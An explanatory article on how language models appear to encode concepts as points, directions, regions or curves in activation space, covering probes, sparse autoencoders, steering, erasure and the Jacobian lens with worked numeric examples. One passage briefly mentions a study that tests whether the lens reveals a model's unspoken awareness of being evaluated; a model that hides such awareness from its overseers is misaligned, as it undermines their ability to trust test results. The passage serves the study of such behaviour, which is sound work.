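# Whether language models represent concepts and human preferences as points in a vector space

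## What does it mean to place a concept at a point?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It represents each word or word fragment as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Three numbers can give a position in a room. The vectors in a large model have thousands of numbers, so they give positions in a space with thousands of dimensions, where length, distance and angle keep their ordinary definitions. Researchers therefore describe meaning geometrically, looking for the position that stands for France, the direction that separates refusing a request from complying with it, or a ring on which the days of the week sit in order. Some also treat human preferences as positions or directions.

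Researchers have not settled how far this description holds. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues surveyed the proposals in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) and found no accepted theory of how models organise meaning. The candidates included directions, polytopes (solids with flat faces), circles and curved surfaces.

### One sentence through a model

Before a language model can process the unfinished sentence "She rowed the boat across the", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units the model works with, which are whole words or fragments of words. Suppose that each word here is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table that it learned in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this table as a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The row for "boat" is the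 same in every sentence.

What happens next makes the sentence matter. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the running vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compresses a layer into one line:

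h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

By the last layer, the vector at the final "the" is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added. It contains information from "rowed" and "boat" and little about the word "the" itself. Elhage and colleagues therefore avoid calling these later vectors "embeddings". The vector at one layer and one position is usually called an activation.

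To get from the last activation to a next word, the model uses a second table, the unembedding, which also holds one vector per token. A token's score is the dot product of the last activation with that token's unembedding vector, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Imagine a model with only two dimensions and three possible next tokens, whose last activation is (2, 1). If "river" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), "lake" has (0, 1) and "piano" has (1, −2), the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing by the total:

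p(token) = e^(score of token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here "river" gets 0.67, "lake" 0.24 and "piano" 0.09. (Real models rescale the last activation first, a step called layer normalisation.)

The dot product also gives us length, distance and angle. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest neighbours. For example, (3, 4) is 1.4 away from (4, 3) and 5 away from (6, 8), but its cosine similarity is 0.96 with (4, 3) and 1 with (6, 8).

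Single coordinates matter much less than these relations. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation would preserve lengths, distances and angles but change the coordinates, so nothing in the design gives any particular coordinate a meaning of its own.

### King, queen and the fixed word vector

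The geometric picture of meaning is older than today's models. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) notes that cognitive scientists had already described concepts as vectors and categories as sets of vectors, usually with numbers obtained by questioning people. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig gave the best-known demonstration with learned vectors in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They trained a small neural network on 320 million words of broadcast news and extracted its input table, which held one fixed vector for each word. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same amount in the same direction. For example, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars".

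Adding and subtracting word vectors gives a way to solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "king" as "woman" relates to "man", we compute king − man + woman and look for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The result is very close to the vector for "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, the best vectors, with 1,600 entries each, got 39.6% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of one percent.

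The example makes the regularity look a little stronger than it is, because researchers normally bar the three words in the question from being the answer. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction on a standard set of analogies, the nearest word was the starting word ("king", in the example) in 93% of cases. For plurals, a method that ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time. Some of the success therefore comes from related words lying close together, whatever the direction between them. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also concluded that the test mixes up several properties, but it measured them separately and still found consistent directions in several standard sets of word vectors.

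### From one point to a cloud

A fixed table gives the bank of a river and the bank that holds money the same vector. Activations avoid this problem because they depend on the surrounding text. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared occurrences of the same word across sentences. In every layer of three early models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2), the best single fixed vector accounted on average for less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations. Ambiguity is not the main cause of this variation, since words like "the" and "of", which have hardly any distinct senses, were among the most variable.

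The same study found that activations in GPT-2's last layer lie in such a narrow cone that two random words have a cosine of almost 1. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" would therefore suggest that they differ, since they would be less similar than two random words. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity of random words.

One word thus becomes a cloud of points, one for each context, and averaging them discards the differences between contexts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, defined a concept's representation as this cloud and studied how context moves points within it. They placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and then in prompts that stressed features such as sensory properties or typical situations, and measured how far and in which direction each activation shifted.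 No single direction explained more than about 15% of the variation in these shifts. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

Even the whole cloud belongs to a word rather than a concept. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out that a model needs to represent that boats float, but also that the word "boat" starts with "b", is in lower case and rhymes with "coat". When they tried the king-and-queen arithmetic on activations from the model Llama-2-7b, it reached 47% accuracy on the raw vectors and 80% after they passed the vectors through the weights of certain attention heads that copy word meanings. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". So the meaning of "boat" is only part of what a model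 computes at that word.

A concept can also be present without its word, because a text can be about something it never names. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that the vector that marks a mathematical concept in a model's activations is nearly at right angles to the vector that makes the model write the concept's name. Similarly, Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue while English has one, but Pierucci and colleagues note that having a word for something is separate from having a representation of it.

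### Conceptual spaces

In cognitive science, Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, proposes a geometry of concepts built from "quality dimensions" such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness. An object is a point, with a value on each dimension, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. A concept is a region, and under a condition Gärdenfors calls Criterion P, a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in it. If two shades both count as red, so must any shade between them. Two frequencies in the sound are generally enough to identify a vowel, and when phoneticians plotted American vowels on those two axes, the examples of each vowel formed a convex region.

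Convexity fits well with the finding that categories have better and worse members. People judge a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and in a convex region some points are more central than others. The argument also works backwards. Start with one prototype per category and assign every point to the nearest prototype. A point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when |x − p|² < |x − q|². The |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

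2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

This condition puts a flat boundary between the two prototypes. Each category is the region left after several cuts along such boundaries, so it is always convex.

Gärdenfors offered convexity as a necessary condition that might not be sufficient, and conceded that psychologists had worked out the dimensions of almost nothing beyond perception. Hernández Conde points out in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that Gärdenfors's fuller theory treats convex regions of a single domain as properties, the sort of thing adjectives express, and concepts as bundles of properties, so describing concepts as regions simplifies the theory.

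Applying Gärdenfors's theory to a language model changes what the axes and points represent. In his theory, each axis stands for a quality and each point for an object, such as a particular apple. The axes of a model's residual stream need not stand for anything, and each point corresponds to one position in one text.

### Four claims about where a concept is

When people say a concept has a place in a model, they may be making any of four claims. The claims imply different results for new examples, for intermediate cases, and for experiments that change an activation during a run to see how the output changes.

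The simplest claim is that a concept is a point. The natural candidate is a centroid, the average of many activations, such as those recorded at the word "Wednesday". A new activation should count as Wednesday if it is closer to that centroid than to the centroid of any other concept. Replacing another activation with the Wednesday centroid should make the model continue as though Wednesday were the topic. The claim predicts only one thing about the space between two centroids, which is that activations resemble a concept less the farther they are from its centroid.

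If a concept is instead a direction, how strongly an activation expresses it depends on how far the activation lies along that direction, so two activations can be very far apart and still express the concept equally. New examples of the concept should score high along the direction whatever else the text is about. A case halfway along should have the property to a moderate degree, and adding a multiple of the direction to almost any activation should strengthen the property. This claim, whose formal version is the linear representation hypothesis, suits properties that are either present or absent, with refusal as the standard example.

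Researchers often compute directions from points. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking a model to talk about a word, recording the activation just before the reply, and subtracting the average activation for 100 other words. The result is a vector from that average to the chosen word's activation. A different set of comparison words would give a somewhat different vector, so a "concept vector" of this kind is always relative to a baseline.

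The third claim treats a concept as a region, as Gärdenfors did. New examples may fall anywhere inside it, far from the centre and from each other. If the region for "bird" is convex, a blend of the activations for "robin" and "penguin" should still fall inside it. Changes that stay inside the region should alter which bird the model writes about, and only a change that crosses the boundary should make it write about something other than a bird. A model's last step produces convex regions for next tokens by construction. The (rescaled) activations for which "river" outscores every other token form a region bounded by flat cuts, by much the same algebra as above. Whether concepts in earlier layers also form convex regions is an empirical question. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes a version for language models that divides the activation space into many local regions, each with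 its own centre and a few directions in which its members vary.

Finally, a concept may be a manifold, a curve or curved surface along which some quantity changes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the model Llama 3.1-8B, though they call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope. A new example should land on the curve at the position that matches its value, so an example between two others should lie between them on the curve. A straight line between those two may leave the curve and pass through points that represent nothing. For example, the average of seven days on a ring is the middle of the ring, which doesn't correspond to any day. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the Wednesday centroid towards the Thursday one, and the output probabilities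 changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect behaviour, but it doesn't by itself establish the curve, because the arc and the straight line between neighbours on a ring nearly coincide. Moving from Monday to Thursday would be a better test.

The four claims overlap. A straight ray is a special case of a manifold, and an arc of the colour circle is convex if "between" means between along the circle, which Criterion P allows. A fair comparison therefore needs a test that does not assume a shape. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) draw random points from a candidate shape, push a model's activations towards them and examine the resulting text. For the concept of animals, a good shape should yield many kinds of animals and nothing else. Over six concepts and four models, flat sheets placed away from the origin did better than single directions or sheets through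 the origin, and most of the gain came from the placement. For concepts with many members, a shape's position matters as well as its direction. Curves did about as well as the best methods on days and years, the two ordered concepts to which the researchers could fit them.

Even if one of the four claims is right, it leaves many questions open. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) observes that geometry alone does not specify how concepts combine, how they connect to the world, or how they are used in reasoning.

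## How is a representation found and tested?

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents the concept of boats, and in what form. We can collect texts about boats and texts about other things, run the model on each, and record one activation per text. With some methods, we then look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the boat texts from the others. With other methods, we change an activation while the model runs and see how this affects what it writes.

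These methods support different conclusions, all of which are easy to reach by mistake. If a pattern tracks the concept, we can decode information about boats from the activations, though the model may not use it. If adding the pattern makes the model write about boats, the pattern is enough to change behaviour. If the model can no longer handle text about boats once we remove the information, the model depends on that information.

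### Reading a concept off labelled activations

The simplest method takes the difference of class means. For example, a model with two-dimensional activations might give (3, 5) and (5, 5) for two texts about boats, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) for two texts about other things. The boat average is (4, 5) and the other average is (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with w. The boat texts score 5.8 and 7, the others score 1.6 and 1.2, and the point halfway between the two averages scores 3.9. A new text with the activation (2, 3) scores 3.6, just below the halfway point, so it is classed as not about boats.

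A linear probe also ends up with a direction, but it learns the direction from its errors. It turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The constant b sets the threshold. With the w above and b = −3.9, the new text gets p = 0.43. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a boat text and −log(1 − p) for any other text. If the new text is about boats, its loss is 0.85. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average loss over all the labelled texts. The label can record any other property, such as whether a model prefers an option or whether its answer is correct.

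Researchers often use the AUC ("area under the curve") to report how well a score works. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1. In the example, both boat texts outscore both of the others, so the AUC is 1. If we add a text about an empty canal, with the activation (2, 6), it scores 6 and outscores one of the boat texts. Only five of the six pairs of boat and non-boat texts are then in the right order, so the AUC drops to 0.83.

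*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 144 labelled examples per concept. The difference of means reached an average AUC of 0.942, and linear probes 0.940. These scores are only slightly higher than the 0.914 reached by a classifier that counted the words in each text and never saw the model's activations. Another language model had written the positive texts to order, and its choice of words revealed the concept.

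Text length, like word counts, is a surface cue. If the boat texts are longer than the rest, a probe can succeed by detecting how far into a text an activation lies. Topic is harder to rule out when the concept is abstract. A probe for deception trained on stories about fraud may detect only finance. Researchers usually guard against such cues by matching the two groups of texts on these features, testing the probe on topics it has not seen, and reporting how well a classifier does from the length or the words alone.

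A powerful enough probe can also learn a task from its training labels even if the model doesn't represent the relevant information. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "boat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe could only learn the random labels by memorising them word by word. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate. The gap between the two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang called selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's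 high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

Low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean the probe is at fault, because accuracy on the random labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whichever shortcut concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one to check whether probes for success were only detecting how far a model had got in its written reasoning. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

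### Finding directions without labels

All of these methods require someone to name the concept first. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the methods therefore mostly sample the part of a model's space that overlaps with concepts people already have.

Principal component analysis works without labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. For the four activations in the example, the first component is about (0.62, 0.79), almost the same as the difference of means, because those texts differ mainly in whether they are about boats. Real texts differ in many ways at once, and in AxBench the first component had an average AUC of only 0.652.

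A sparse autoencoder is more ambitious. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, while using only a few of them at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the features up:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

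Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. The list z has many more entries than x, but most of them are zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, which may not hold if some concepts lie along curves.

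The features have no names when training ends, so another language model typically reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a description of it. These descriptions can be poor. When Wu and colleagues picked features by their existing descriptions, the average AUC for detecting a concept was 0.695. When they used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, it rose to 0.917. So for many concepts, the dictionary contained a useful direction, but its description was wrong.

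### Changing an activation and watching the output

To steer a model, we add a multiple of a direction to its activations during a run:

h → h + αw

With α = 2, the new text's activation moves from (2, 3) to (3.2, 4.6). Its score rises from 3.6 to 5.6, and the probe's probability rises from 0.43 to 0.85. The higher score follows from the arithmetic, so the test is whether the model now writes about boats.

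A method that detects a concept well can still be bad at steering a model's text toward it. Wu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the three judgments into a score from 0 to 2. The difference of means scored 0.239 and linear probes scored 0.098, although the two had detected concepts equally well. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.894.

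One reason for the gap is that the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the model stores it. Suppose the first coordinate holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it uses the direction (1, −1), while the concept lies along (1, 0). Steering with the probe would also change the second coordinate, which doesn't contain the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar distinction when they take a feature's direction from a sparse autoencoder's decoder rather than its encoder, because the encoder's weights only have to detect the feature.

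Steering too hard causes another problem. With α = 10, the activation in the example becomes (8, 11), which scores 13.6, nearly twice as high as any real text. The model is then responding to an activation that no text may ever produce, so its output may tell us little about how it normally uses the direction. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method, and in earlier layers the presence of the concept first rose and then fell as steering got stronger. These results are consistent with this problem, but AxBench did not measure how unnatural the steered activations were.

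Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some of the poor results for sparse autoencoders came from bad labels and settings. They labelled features using tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then worked about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on several of the sites, though prompting still worked better overall. They kept only the features that best matched a tag, so the result shows that some features steer well, but not whether every concept has one. They also describe steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

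Even clean steering only shows that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour. To find out whether the model needs it, we have to take it away. The obvious way is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along w:

h → h − (h·w)w

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that erasing what a probe reads usually fails to remove the information. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and our probe reads the first coordinate. Erasing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if later layers read the first coordinate, and doesn't change if they read the second. We can't learn from either result whether the model needs y, because y is still there.

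In Jiang's experiments on small models that tracked things such as the depth of nested brackets, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case after Jiang erased one direction. The remedy is to keep erasing the direction that each new probe finds until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions does damage in any case, so Jiang compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. Erasing the information reduced two pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the models depended on something in the erased subspace. But the subspace may also have held other useful information, and a value that the model encoded non-linearly could survive the erasure.

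### Swapping part of an activation between two inputs

Deleting information leaves the model with an unusual activation, so researchers often swap in the corresponding information from another text. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps a network takes to solve a task, and tests whether one of those steps has its own subspace.

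Their smallest example is a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its middle layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network then adds the two coordinates and answers "true" if the total is above 1.8. Copying the first coordinate from the second case into the first gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If that coordinate stood for the first input, the answer should have changed to "true". The answer does change to "true" if we rotate the layer back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate, and then rotate it forward again. The first input therefore has its own direction in the middle layer, but that direction does not line up with a coordinate.

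In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it from many pairs of inputs. The researchers then report how often a swap has the effect that the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues got 100% for a network that judged whether two pairs of objects matched in the same way. They also got 100% for a language model that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But researchers can get a perfect score and still be wrong about what they swapped. In the language model, the subspace for "implies" turned out to contain the identities of the two words and no separate representation of the relation between them.

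Rotations are fairly restricted maps, and some concepts may need more flexible ones. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained such maps on randomly initialised language models and got 100% on a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something. These models had learned nothing, so the result came entirely from the maps. Keeping the map linear prevents this, but it requires assuming that concepts have a linear form, which may be what we want to test.

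### Finding the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that combines reading and intervention. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words if the occasion arises, even if it never does.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks what would happen to the model's later outputs if an activation changed very slightly. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final activation per unit of change in one coordinate at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for the current position and all later ones, and averaged it over a thousand prompts:

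J = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at this layer)

Multiplying the unembedding table by J gives one vector per token at each layer. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "river" had the unembedding vector (1, 0). Suppose that at some middle layer, nudging either coordinate raises the other coordinate of the final activation by the same amount. The lens vector for "river" at that layer is then (0, 1). The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding directly, so it would use (1, 0) and fail to detect "river". The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to output a word from how the model is using it in one particular text.

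The researchers then swapped concepts. They measured how much of each of two lens vectors an activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of cases for the smallest model and 70% for two larger ones.

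Swapping the middle step, "spider", worked about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the answer. It is also evidence against the explanation that the first swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

Another experiment shows that a model can use decodable information for one task and not for another. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

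Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for the unspoken middle steps from differences of means, without using the lens. They split each vector into a part made from up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the relevant lens coordinates fixed. Most of a concept vector can therefore have little effect on the behaviour the vector controls.

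Earlier researchers had already used Jacobians to capture single relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, as the study acknowledges. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is subtitled "Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?", though it describes the result as interesting. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, assesses the study more fully. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and found that claim much more interesting than the lens itself. He noted that versions of the lens restricted to a single output position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in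 the study's tests, so most of the gain came from counting effects on later words. He also did not consider the method canonical, since autoencoders or probes might find the same memory.

An independent comparison in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It looked for words that the model Minerva-7B held back, and in the later middle layers the Jacobian lens found them in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usefulness of the Jacobian lens vectors for interventions as a real advance, because earlier lenses were mostly tools for reading.

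The lens gives vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The vectors also depend on the texts used for the average, according to Elie's *J-space, open models*, a set of informal experiments that an AI system largely ran. The lens also may not detect concepts reliably, even though it can be used to swap them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether it could reveal a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic's choice of words gave a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely better than chance, and a longer list of words raised it to 0.717.

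## Do distances and angles carry meaning?

Centroids, cosine similarities and right angles are only informative if distances and angles in a model's space mean something. Training doesn't guarantee this. A model's outputs depend on the last activation only through its dot products with the unembedding vectors, and sets of vectors with very different distances and angles can have the same dot products.

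### Two geometries for one model

Call the last activation λ and a token's unembedding vector γ, so that the token's score is λ·γ. Now take any invertible matrix A, meaning any stretching, squashing or shearing of the space that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The new score is

((A⁻¹)ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ

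Every score and probability stays the same, but distances and angles change. The table shows this for the earlier example of "river", "lake" and "piano" when A has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5).

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Last activation | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| "river" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "lake" | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| "piano" | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Scores of the three tokens | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
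| Distance from "river" to "lake" | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Distance from "river" to "piano" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine of "river" and "lake" | 0 | −0.71 |
| Cosine of "river" and "piano" | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The nearest token to "river" is "lake" in the original version and "piano" in the transformed one, yet both versions assign the same probability to every text. The rotations that Elhage and colleagues described are the special case in which A preserves lengths and angles.

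We can also add the same vector β to every unembedding vector. This adds λ·β to every token's score, so the probabilities after softmax stay the same. But the cosines between the unembedding vectors change again, because cosine depends on where the origin is.

Such transformations preserve some geometric properties. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", the two differences remain parallel. The midpoint of two vectors remains their midpoint, and a convex region remains convex. So the choice of A doesn't affect whether a concept has a direction, but it can affect whether two directions are at right angles and which centroid is nearest to a vector.

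In practice, A can affect training somewhat, because layer normalisation and the usual penalties on large weights both depend on ordinary length. These may favour one version over another, but they have no obvious connection with meaning.

### Letting concepts define the right angles

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out this problem and proposed choosing a geometry that fits the concepts. They define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for the concept male-to-female, and so do "man" and "woman". The concept has a direction γ_W in the unembedding space if the difference within every such pair is a positive multiple of γ_W:

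γ(queen) − γ(king) = a γ_W, with a > 0

The number a can vary from pair to pair. This is one formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers had also called a concept linear when a linear probe could read it, or when adding a vector could change it, and Park and colleagues proved how the three ideas are related. For probes, the proof takes one line. The softmax formula implies that the log of the odds of "queen" against "king" is the difference between their scores:

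log [p(queen) / p(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a (λ·γ_W)

So γ_W is already a linear probe for the next word. To steer the model, we add a different direction, λ_W, to the activation. Adding it should make female words more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of sex. In symbols, λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every such concept Z. English-to-French is one of these, because both languages have words for kings and queens.

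The causal inner product is a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which independently variable concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues used this version:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. We can estimate it from the unembedding table alone, counting each token once however common it is. The formula rests on the assumption that knowing a word picked at random from the vocabulary is French gives us almost no information about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

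Suppose the whole vocabulary is "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The male-to-female direction is then (2, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1), and the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. The covariance matrix of the vocabulary has the rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 1) gives (0, 4). The dot product of (0, 4) and (2, 0) is 0, so the two directions are at right angles under the causal inner product.

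We can use the same matrix to steer the model. Adding (2, 0) to the activation raises the score of "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but it also raises the score of "roi" by 2, so the model becomes more likely to write French. Multiplying (2, 0) by the inverse covariance matrix gives (2, −2). Adding (2, −2) instead still raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king".

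This measure avoids the original obstacle. When A transforms the unembedding vectors, their covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(Au)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, countries and their capitals, and pairs of languages. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, computed the concept's direction from the remaining pairs, and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

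Most concepts were nearly at right angles to each other under the causal inner product. This alone is weak evidence, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the language pairs, and these exceptions are more informative.

The steering test went as the theory predicts. Given "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding larger and larger multiples of the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the most likely word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a similar test, steering barely changed the odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalisation.

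However, the right-angle condition doesn't determine a single inner product. In a space with d dimensions it leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing them, so they took the simplest option. The angle between two concepts that aren't independent, such as two verb forms, therefore still depends partly on that choice. The theory also covers only the last activation and the unembedding table. Most of the experiments in this field use activations from middle layers, where nobody has an equally simple recipe for the right inner product. (Later work extended the theory to hierarchies of concepts and to polytopes.)

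### Why raw cosines mislead

Most researchers still use ordinary cosine similarity, and the narrow cone that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2 remains a problem in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the average cosine between random activations in six models from five families ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

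Adding the same vector to two others can raise the cosine between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting (10, 10) removes the effect, which is why many researchers subtract the average activation before comparing activations.

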